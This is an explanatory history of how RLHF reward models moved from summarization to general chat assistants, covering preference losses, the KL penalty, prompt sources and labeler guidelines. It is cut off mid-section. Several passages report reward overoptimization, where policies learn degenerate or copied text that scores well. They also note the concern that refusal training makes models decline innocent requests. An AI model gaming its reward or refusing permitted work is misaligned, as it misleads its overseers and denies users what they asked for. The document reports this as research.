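# How reward models were extended from single tasks to general-purpose chat assistants, 2021–2023

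## What a reward model is, and how it worked for a single task

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers train it to give higher numbers to answers people prefer, using comparisons in which a paid labeler reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Once the network predicts these choices reasonably well, its score becomes the reward for training a second network, the language model that writes the answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both depend heavily on it, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick noted in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023).

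The method started with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and reached large language models in 2019. For the next two years, most reward models for text judged a single task, usually summarizing. Between 2021 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta extended them to general chat assistants, where the scores have to make sense whether the user asks for a poem, advice about a rash or help with a burglary. Most of the method carried over from the single task, where it is easier to follow because everyone involved more or less knew what a good answer was.

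### Why people's choices replace a written rule

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, which someone has to supply. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write that goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough approximation often satisfies the approximation without doing the task. But people can recognize the result when they see it, so Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a network to predict the choice.

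Summaries pose the same problem. Researchers did have a written rule for them, ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of a summary overlaps with a human-written reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with labelers' choices between pairs of summaries. When both summaries came from a model trained by imitation, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one the labeler preferred about 57% of the time. When both came from their best model, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Training a model to imitate human summaries has a different weakness, since it does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing an unexpected synonym.

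Labelers compare answers instead of grading them because grades can be inconsistent. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first had labelers grade answers from 1 to 10. Two good labelers would use the scale differently, and their grades drifted as the language model changed and they got used to its new output. When labelers choose between answers side by side, they don't have to decide what each grade means.

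Labelers could in principle supply the reward directly, one answer at a time, but training uses too many answers for people to judge them all. Ziegler and colleagues trained each language model on 2 million sampled answers but had at most 60,000 human judgments. The reward model learns from those judgments to score the rest of the answers.

### The three steps

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the procedure in the form that became standard and credited it to the two summarization papers.

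The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take a language model that has already learned to predict internet text and train it further to imitate example answers. As examples, Stiennon and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read).

Next, to train the reward model, the developers sample answers from the models they have so far, and labelers compare them. The reward model begins as a copy of the supervised model with a new, untrained final layer that outputs a single number. The copied layers already encode a good deal about language, so the model mainly has to learn to judge answers.

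The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the finished answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. All three companies used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, so that a single batch with high scores by chance cannot ruin it. No human reads the answers during this stage. Developers can afterwards collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

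### How a choice becomes a number

A labeler's pick is a yes or a no, while the reward model outputs a score. Christiano and colleagues linked the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B, both to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points gives the probability that one beats the other.

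Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 point above the rejected one. The predicted chance of that choice is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Other gaps work out as follows.

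| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

A comparison that the network already gets right by a wide margin contributes almost nothing, and a confident mistake contributes a lot. (Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four summaries, and their loss reduces to this one when there are only two.)

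The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt also don't directly show whether a score of 2 on one prompt is as good as a score of 2 on another.

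The other consequence is that a gap measures how reliably people choose one answer, which is not quite the same as how much better that answer is. If 73% of labelers pick A over B, the loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of about 1. A trivial flaw that everybody notices can therefore produce a wider gap than a serious one that half the labelers miss. The formula also somewhat underestimates labelers' mistakes at large gaps, because it makes the chance of a mistake approach zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

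### The KL penalty and rejection sampling

A policy that chases the score alone soon leaves ordinary language behind. Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from one such run, on a task of continuing stories cheerfully, and the policy had settled on strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

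Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to that answer, and π_SFT(y|x) the probability that the supervised model gave to it. The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05, and their larger policy ended at a divergence of 14, so the penalty subtracted about 0.7 points of reward on average. They used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers similar to those in the reward model's training data, where the model's scores are somewhat reliable.

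An accident at OpenAI shows that the KL penalty can keep a policy's text natural but can do little about a wrong reward. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The penalty still held the policy to natural English, while the reward pushed it towards whatever labelers liked least. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

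Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. Developers draw N answers from a language model, score them all with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one. Lambert (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics*, uses the term only when developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, and uses "best-of-N" when they only select an answer. Stiennon and colleagues used both names for selection alone. The divergence from the supervised model is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N, so it is only 3.2 when keeping the best of 64 summaries. They found that rejection sampling and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at equal average reward, though PPO diverged further from the supervised model. The drawback of rejection sampling is that the model must generate N answers for each one the user sees.

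### Two attempts at summarization

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Their prompts were CNN and Daily Mail news articles and Reddit posts, cut to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The instructions for judging summaries, only a few lines long, described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one as including information missing from the text. They collected 60,000 human judgments for each of the two datasets.

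The resulting policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in their summaries of news articles. Labelers preferred the Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions didn't tell labelers to mark it down. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labelers were checking for copied sentences because it was quicker than checking for truth. The reward model had learned the labelers' preference for copying, which was not what the researchers wanted.

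Stiennon and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and spent much of their effort on the labelers. The researchers trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held occasional video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest. Before reading the post or comparing two summaries of it, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities. The prompts came from a filtered set of 123,169 Reddit posts, and the final dataset held 64,832 comparisons.

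Their instructions described a good summary as a shorter text that serves the same purpose as the post and conveys the same information. Labelers were to consider essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, giving more weight to the qualities listed first, with no fixed rule for trading one against another. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of this advantage came from the policies writing longer summaries. With length held equal, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

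Stiennon and colleagues then deliberately optimized too hard against an earlier version of the reward model. They trained a series of policies with different KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the output with the human-written summaries. With light training, people liked the summaries more. With further training, the reward model kept predicting gains while the labelers' ratings got worse, until its predictions ran opposite to their ratings. At a KL divergence of 250, the summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by question marks, swearing and "pls". Summaries of other posts were nearly the same, though the rough gist was still there. This is called overoptimization, and Lambert and colleagues still listed it among the known problems of reward models in 2023.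 Using a written rule instead of a reward model does not avoid the problem. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries for a high ROUGE score, the summaries stopped improving sooner and at a lower quality.

### Why "better" was easy to define

Every prompt in this work was an implicit request for a summary, and labelers could check each claim in a summary against the source text. Stiennon and colleagues kept only human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and capped the policy's at 48, which removed most of the disagreement about length. Nobody had to decide whether the model should refuse. The researchers could do the task as well as anyone, so they could use their own judgments as the standard. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

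Those figures also show that the definition of a good summary, though easy to write down, did not settle every case. Ziegler and colleagues complained that labelers often had to choose between summaries with different faults, and that honest people, themselves included, did so inconsistently. One pair from the later work was about a woman without a mother in her life who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. The first summary captured her situation but got a detail wrong, while the second was accurate but missed the point. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

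The reward model's definition of a better summary was also specific to one kind of prompt. About two thirds of the Reddit posts concerned relationships, and many such posts end by asking for advice. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice. Their smaller reward model scored the original summary higher only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the larger one. The smaller model had most likely learned from its training posts to treat a request for advice as part of what makes a summary better.

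Stiennon and colleagues wrote that deciding what makes a good summary is "fairly straightforward", but that researchers' own labels could probably no longer serve as the gold standard for tasks where people disagree about the right behavior.

### The works that follow

- **December 2021:** Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed a general-purpose assistant as a testbed for alignment research.
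- **March 2022:** Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they trained to follow written instructions of many kinds.
- **April 2022:** Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a chat assistant on comparisons for both qualities.
- **July 2023:** Touvron and colleagues at Meta, in *Llama 2*, described Llama 2-Chat, which they trained with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

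## Where the prompts came from

Every comparison begins with a prompt, so a reward model can only learn what a better answer looks like for the kinds of request in its training data. Researchers call the mix of requests they draw prompts from the prompt distribution. For the summarization models, it consisted of Reddit posts and news articles. A reward model can score any text, but when a request is unlike everything in its training data, no labeler's choice supports the score.

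Prompts matter again during reinforcement learning, when the policy is trained on a long list of them. If the list contains requests that the reward model was not trained to judge, the policy drifts towards whatever happens to score well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did not expect their reward models to agree with people on conversations quite different from those in the training data.

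A general assistant needs a broad mix of requests from the start. But people adapt their requests to the system they are using, and they don't send instructions to a model that can't follow them.

### OpenAI's customers

OpenAI ran into this difficulty with GPT-3. Customers used the model through an API, a service that lets other software send it text and receive the text it produces. GPT-3 continues a text instead of obeying it, so customers wrote openings for it to continue. Among the examples of such prompts that Ouyang and colleagues printed is a numbered list of baby names that breaks off after "Theo", leaving the model to supply the third. Customers rarely sent instructions, so OpenAI had its labelers write the first ones. They wrote three kinds:

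- **Plain:** The labeler made up any task at all, with the aim of variety.
- **Few-shot:** The labeler wrote an instruction, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet", and several pairs of queries and answers to go with it. From K pairs the researchers could make K training examples, each time showing the model K − 1 pairs and leaving it to answer the remaining query.
- **User-based:** The labeler wrote a prompt for a use that someone had described when applying for access to the API. To keep the applications anonymous, another labeler first turned them into vague descriptions without identifying details.

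OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model by supervised fine-tuning on this material and released a test version on the API in early 2021. It could then collect the instructions that customers typed to the model. It took prompts only from the Playground, a web page where customers try out models by hand, and excluded those sent by customers' finished products. Consent was easier to get in the Playground because OpenAI notified users, whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model, that it might train later models on their prompts.

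The researchers then filtered out prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, to remove repeated uses of the same template with different contents. They also kept at most about 200 prompts per user, according to the paper's main text, or per organization, according to its appendix. The average customer contributed about five prompts to the reward model's training set, so no more than 3% of customers can have reached the limit. The researchers put all of a customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set, so that the tests would measure how the models handled requests from unfamiliar customers. Finally, they removed training prompts that contained personal information.

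That left 33,207 prompts for training the reward model, 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from labelers. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, many of them variations on the same few-shot instruction. All 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers.

Labelers sorted the customer prompts in the reward model's data into ten use cases. The researchers made up the examples below to resemble real requests.

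| Use case | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | Reply as Marv, a chatbot that answers sarcastically |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
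| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate from 1 to 10 how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | "start with where" |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a story that the prompt includes |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in a news article |

Summarization, the only task of the earlier reward models, made up only about 4% of requests. Almost half the prompts asked for new text, where many different answers can be good and there is usually no source to check them against. About a quarter of the training prompts also set explicit conditions, such as a maximum length. Labelers marked 7.9% as ambiguous and 6.9% as containing sensitive content. Half the prompts were no longer than 64 tokens, and the longest was 2,032.

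The prompts were also almost all in English. An automatic classifier put the English share of the whole dataset at about 96%, and the researchers thought the true figure might be 99% or more. The rest was in at least 20 other languages. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers to the API from a waitlist that began with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the customer base towards the company's own networks.

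### Requests that labelers made up

At Anthropic and Meta, the people who compared the answers also wrote the requests.

Anthropic's crowdworkers asked a language model for help with anything that can be done in text, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision. The model gave two answers to each message, the worker chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In a separate set of conversations, workers tried to provoke harmful answers. Each prompt included the whole conversation so far, so the reward model also had to judge answers to corrections and follow-up questions, which a collection of isolated instructions would include only by chance. Bai and colleagues chose conversation partly because people can carry out almost any text task through it, pasting in source material if they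 need to.

The researchers also selected workers partly for the quality of their prompts. They read samples of the conversations and kept the people whose writing was sophisticated and varied, rather than checking whether workers picked the same answers as the researchers. They did this because they thought interesting writers would also be good judges. At the time, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers generally discouraged repetition, and suspected workers who had done the task many times were moving on to more esoteric subjects.

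For reinforcement learning, Anthropic supplemented the workers' requests with artificial ones. The researchers showed a large language model about ten good human requests at a time and had it write similar ones. They added the resulting 369,000 prompts to 137,000 human-written ones from the dataset, so a model had written 73% of the prompts used to train the policy. Policies learned about as efficiently from the artificial prompts as from the human ones, and the researchers combined the two for variety. It is unclear how much variety this method can add, because a model imitating a few human requests can produce variations and combinations of them but is unlikely to produce a kind of request that no person had thought of.

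*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar procedure at Meta. An annotator wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers. The researchers used pairs mainly to maximize the variety of prompts. Ranking more answers to each prompt, as InstructGPT's labelers did, takes longer, so the same hours of work cover fewer prompts.

Touvron and colleagues stated that their examples for supervised fine-tuning included no data from Meta's users. Meta's annotators wrote the prompts for the comparisons they made, but slightly more than half of the comparisons that the company assembled for its reward models came from public datasets. These included Anthropic's conversations, OpenAI's Reddit summaries and questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The researchers started with the public datasets while they waited for their own annotations. They kept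 them because they saw no harm to the reward models and thought that the extra breadth might make the models harder to exploit.

### Judging a stranger's request

OpenAI's labelers mostly compared answers to requests that someone else had written. Their instructions were to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. They could see the prompt but not what it was for. One made-up example reads "Johnathan Silver goes to the market every day, and brings back a", and someone typing that might want a single word, a whole story, or just to see what the model would do. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a labeler's reading could differ from the user's intention. When it does, the reward model learns the labeler's reading. Labelers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, and they must have misread others without realizing it.

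In Anthropic's and Meta's arrangement, the crowdworkers who wrote the prompts also chose between the answers, so nobody had to guess what a prompt's writer wanted. For example, a crowdworker who asks for a toast for her brother's wedding knows whether she wants it to be funny. If both answers miss the point, she can say so in her next message, and her choice between the next two answers will reflect what she meant. This arrangement also avoids most of the privacy problem.

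Workers paid to invent requests usually have no use for the answers, so they may miss faults that would trouble someone who needed the answer. They also seem to include less material in their prompts. Customers pasted emails, articles and instruction manuals into the Playground, and the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data averaged 199 tokens. Touvron and colleagues counted an average of 18 tokens per prompt in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 31 in Meta's. The gap is wide, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the companies divided text into tokens differently and the chat prompts came with earlier turns of conversation.

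OpenAI benefited mainly from the number of people who wrote the prompts. At about five prompts each, the 26,584 customer prompts represent roughly 5,000 customers, each with their own reasons for writing them. No team of labelers could invent that range of requests. Twenty good writers would ask about things that interest them, and few would probably think of turning a pasted résumé into a profile or extracting course titles from a table.

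Besides occasionally guessing wrong about what strangers' requests meant, labelers skipped prompts they could not interpret, and OpenAI generally told them to skip those they lacked the expertise to judge. The reward model was therefore trained on few comparisons for obscure and specialized requests. The prompts for reinforcement learning needed no labels, so nobody had to skip any, and the policy was presumably trained on some requests of the kinds labelers had skipped.

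None of the three companies had users compare answers to their own real requests, which would have combined the advantages of both arrangements.

### Public task collections as an alternative

Public datasets were a cheaper source of prompts. Researchers in natural language processing had been building them for years, for tasks such as classifying reviews or answering questions about a passage. In 2021, two groups gathered many of these datasets into large collections, called FLAN and T0, and added written instructions. The collections were not broad enough, so OpenAI still needed its customers' prompts.

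Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with two models they made by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one on about a million examples from the FLAN collection and the other on about a million from T0. They used their own reward model to choose the best version of each. Labelers compared the models' answers to prompts from the API and preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3, but only about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt.

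The researchers offered two explanations. First, public datasets favor tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended generation and brainstorming, which have no answer key for a computer to grade against, made up about 57%. Second, public datasets have trouble covering a wide variety of inputs, at least of the kind that real users care about.

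However, InstructGPT had another advantage because it was trained with reinforcement learning and the other two models were not. OpenAI's supervised model is a fairer comparison, since it too had only learned to imitate example answers. It learned from about 13,000 prompts, compared with a million examples for the other models, yet labelers still preferred it to the FLAN model about 70% of the time and to the T0 model about 73% of the time. So most of the gap existed before any reward model was used. Customers had written only about a ninth of the 13,000 prompts, which suggests that the tasks labelers made up were much closer to real use than the public datasets were. The example answers may also explain some of the preference, because OpenAI's labelers both wrote them and judged the test.

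The test prompts also suited InstructGPT. They came from Playground customers whose prompts had not been used in training, but who had written them for an InstructGPT model. To see how much this helped, the researchers repeated their comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results hardly changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The researchers did not claim that customers' prompts could replace the public collections, and thought the broadest model would be trained on both.

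A year later, Touvron and colleagues at Meta reached a similar view of public data. They started supervised fine-tuning with public instruction datasets and found that many were not varied or good enough, especially for conversation. They replaced millions of outside examples with 27,540 that annotators wrote for them, and their results improved notably. Because they changed quality and variety together, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

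### The missing false premises

Even 33,207 prompts from thousands of people left gaps. Ouyang and colleagues give an example of a failure in which the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was asked, "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" The model's response was that there was no clear answer but many theories. According to the response, some experts believed that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and others thought that it had to do with refueling the body after exertion. The response included a caveat that no hard scientific evidence supported any of this, and it ended by leaving the importance of eating socks up to each individual.

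The researchers suspected that few prompts in the training set assumed something false and that the model had generalized poorly to those that did. This is plausible because the better answer to most questions accepts their premise. Customers trying to get work done seldom ask questions with false premises, and a reward model learns to prefer answers that dispute the premise only if labelers have seen such questions and picked such answers. The researchers thought that labelers could fix much of the problem by deliberately writing prompts that exposed it. They did not test the diagnosis or the remedy, and they had picked the example about eating socks to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how often the fault occurred.

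Rarity alone does not explain why InstructGPT failed on prompts with false premises. French and computer code were also rare in the training data, yet InstructGPT handled both better than GPT-3 did, though imperfectly. A request for a story calls for much the same behavior in French as in English, but a false premise calls for the opposite of the usual behavior, which a model does not learn from ordinary examples, however many there are.

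### What people ask for now

OpenAI's table of use cases described developers and early enthusiasts trying out a new tool in 2021. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, OpenAI has published data on what a much larger public asks for. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, took one message from each and used language models to sort the messages by topic, so that no person read them. Three topics accounted for nearly 80% of use: practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring and creative ideas), seeking information, and writing, which includes editing, translating and summarizing. The United Nations University, in *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, put practical guidance at about 29%. Seeking information had risen from 14% to 24%, while writing had fallen from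 36% to 24%.

The two sets of categories match only roughly. In the InstructGPT column, "writing" covers generation, rewriting and summarization, "advice and ideas" covers brainstorming, and "factual questions" covers open question answering.

| Kind of request | Prompts for InstructGPT's reward model | ChatGPT messages, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and changing text | 56% | 24% |
| Advice, teaching and ideas | 11% | 29% |
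| Factual questions | 12% | 24% |
| Everything else | 20% | 23% |

Some of the difference comes from how the studies counted prompts. Before counting the InstructGPT prompts, OpenAI removed repeated templates and limited the number of prompts from heavy users. Its "open question answering" category also included questions, such as how to take a derivative, that the later study might count as tutoring. But the shift away from writing is too large for counting alone to explain, and it continued within the later study, where the categories stayed the same.

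The change makes the labeler's job harder. Anyone who reads English can compare two versions of a Facebook ad, but which of two pieces of advice is better depends on the asker's circumstances and on facts the labeler may not know. Labelers classed only 3.9% of InstructGPT's test prompts as requests for advice. "Practical guidance" is a broader category because it also includes tutoring (about 10% of ChatGPT messages), but the 2021 mix would still have given a reward model few examples of what is now the most common kind of request.

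Personal use has also grown. A 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues classed 53% of messages as unrelated to work in June 2024 and 73% a year later. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), newer OpenAI data from 100,000 conversations showed the work-related share still falling through December 2025. In the 2025 study, about 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to produce something, and 11% only expressed a thought or feeling. This last group fits poorly into a scheme that assumes every prompt sets a task for the labeler to identify.

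Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages in that study, which probably understates how much people use AI for it because the study left out business accounts. OpenAI's regularly updated dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 and leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI warns that the data likely underrepresents business and technical uses.

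ChatGPT's users have also changed. Among active users whose names suggested a gender, the share with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the first months after release to 48% by June 2025. OpenAI reported further growth across age groups and countries in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August 2026, and that practical guidance, writing and seeking information were still the three leading uses. The fastest-growing use was creating, analyzing and finding images and other media, which made up 7.8% of messages. That is nearly twice summarization's share of InstructGPT's prompts, and a text-only reward model cannot score images.

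## What labelers were told to prefer

Labelers could check summaries against a source text, but many requests to a general assistant don't come with one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta therefore had to explain what "better" meant in terms that would fit almost any request. They differed mainly in how much they left to the labelers' judgment.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these criteria because the words were easy to remember and seemed to cover most of what people would want from such a system.

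- **Helpful:** The assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, unless the task is harmful, and does it concisely. It asks for details it needs. Ideally it also redirects ill-informed requests, for example by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, which is meant for programming a processor almost directly.
- **Honest:** The assistant gives accurate information with the right amount of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. It is also honest about its own abilities, which takes more than imitating the way a humble expert talks.
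- **Harmless:** The assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. What counts as harmful varies with the culture, the user and the situation.

These criteria overlap. If it is always harmful to withhold something that would benefit a person, then a perfectly harmless assistant is also a helpful one. An assistant that serves people who value honesty must also be honest. Askell and colleagues still kept the criteria separate because active harm is easier to recognize than a withheld benefit, and because honesty seemed important enough to watch on its own. They considered adding a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended them.

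The criteria can also conflict. Telling a writer that her novel is dull will hurt her feelings, but it may still be in her interest, so in principle there is a best answer for her. But if someone asks for help with a bomb to use on somebody else, the assistant can't help one person without harming another. Askell and colleagues concluded that a single system very likely can't be fully aligned with any two people, since their wishes will conflict somewhere. They left deployers responsible for the definition of alignment they choose.

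### OpenAI's rules for trade-offs

Ouyang and colleagues adopted these criteria for InstructGPT but replaced honesty with truthfulness, which only requires a model's statements to be true. Judging honesty would have meant comparing those statements with the model's beliefs, which the researchers had no way to determine.

The labelers' instructions defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention. Such an answer is clear, doesn't ramble, and addresses the question the user meant to ask, even if they worded it badly. It also doesn't assume that "football" means American football. A truthful answer doesn't invent facts or mislead, and when the user supplies a text to summarize, it adds no details of its own. If the user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer disputes the premise instead of saying "It's not totally clear." A harmless answer doesn't cause people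 physical, psychological or social harm, or damage property, the environment or important institutions. Bad real-world advice counted as harm. Sexual or violent content was a fault only if the user hadn't asked for it.

For most tasks, labelers were to rate the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one. They could reverse this order if three conditions held:

1. The other answer was much more helpful.
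2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task was not in a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

If two answers were about equally helpful but had different faults, labelers preferred the one less likely to harm the people the task would affect most. If they couldn't tell from the task, they marked a tie. For borderline cases, they chose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. This test works well for a question about a refund but is harder to apply to a request for a horror story.

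All these rules come from the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations. While producing the training data, labelers were told to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned from choices made under different priorities from those labelers used to judge the finished policies.

Ouyang and colleagues said they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. But putting these first in training would have meant deciding what the model should refuse, and they left that for later. Different applications carry different risks, so they thought refusals should probably be adjustable. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would start refusing innocent requests. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when doing so could lead to harm. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's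 output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

Early in the project, labelers also marked whether each answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. A paragraph of insults does harm if a company's chatbot sends it to a customer, but it could be useful for training a filter to detect insults. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Violent and denigrating answers were too rare for the researchers to find statistically significant differences between models.

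### Anthropic's and Meta's instructions

Anthropic gave labelers looser instructions. Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to define helpfulness and harmlessness, and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. The basic instruction was to choose the more helpful and honest answer, or the more harmful one when the worker was trying to provoke harmful answers. The researchers hoped that many varied judgments would be about as useful as a smaller set they had checked more carefully.

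However, Anthropic also linked the workers' basic instructions to a longer page, which described the ideal assistant as helpful in the way a friend or an expert would be. Someone in a difficult personal situation might want empathy, while someone with a practical question wants a concise answer. Anthropic told workers to be suspicious of statistics and web links, and never to reward the assistant for claiming that it had looked something up, because it had no internet access. They were to expect even more humility on important or sensitive questions, along with a recommendation to seek expert advice.

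In one of the page's worked examples, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. Quoting an exact price of $317 is a "terrible response" because the assistant can't know it. In a good response, the assistant says it can't search the internet and so can't help. In the best one, it admits the same limitation but estimates a few hundred dollars, reasoning that the distance is roughly two thousand miles. Dallas and Atlanta are only about 700 miles apart, so even Anthropic's example of the best answer contained a false claim that a worker could easily have missed.

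The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Workers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking. A reward model is trained only on the workers' choices, so an instruction they don't follow has no effect on it.

Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular workers a list of more advanced things to try. One was to ask nonsensical questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, and to expect the assistant to contradict them. Ouyang and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for InstructGPT's answer about eating socks.

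Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety so that it could make each set more specific. For helpfulness, annotators judged how well an answer fulfilled the request and provided the information the user wanted. For safety, they wrote prompts they thought would draw an unsafe answer from the model, then picked the safest response. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could win a helpfulness comparison but would violate the safety guidelines.

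Meta's safety guidelines covered three kinds of risk: criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities (including self-harm and eating disorders), and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, law and money. They also listed ways to disguise a request, including role play, metaphor, misspelling and false premises. A good response first dealt with any immediate danger, then explained the risks, then gave more information if possible. Meta revised the guidelines as it identified new risks.

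### One request under each set of instructions

Suppose a user who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks whether they can safely take ibuprofen for a headache. One answer says flatly that the two are fine together. A second explains that ibuprofen can interfere with some blood-pressure drugs and suggests asking a pharmacist about the particular tablets. A third refuses to give medical advice. Applying each company's instructions to this invented case gives roughly the following rankings.

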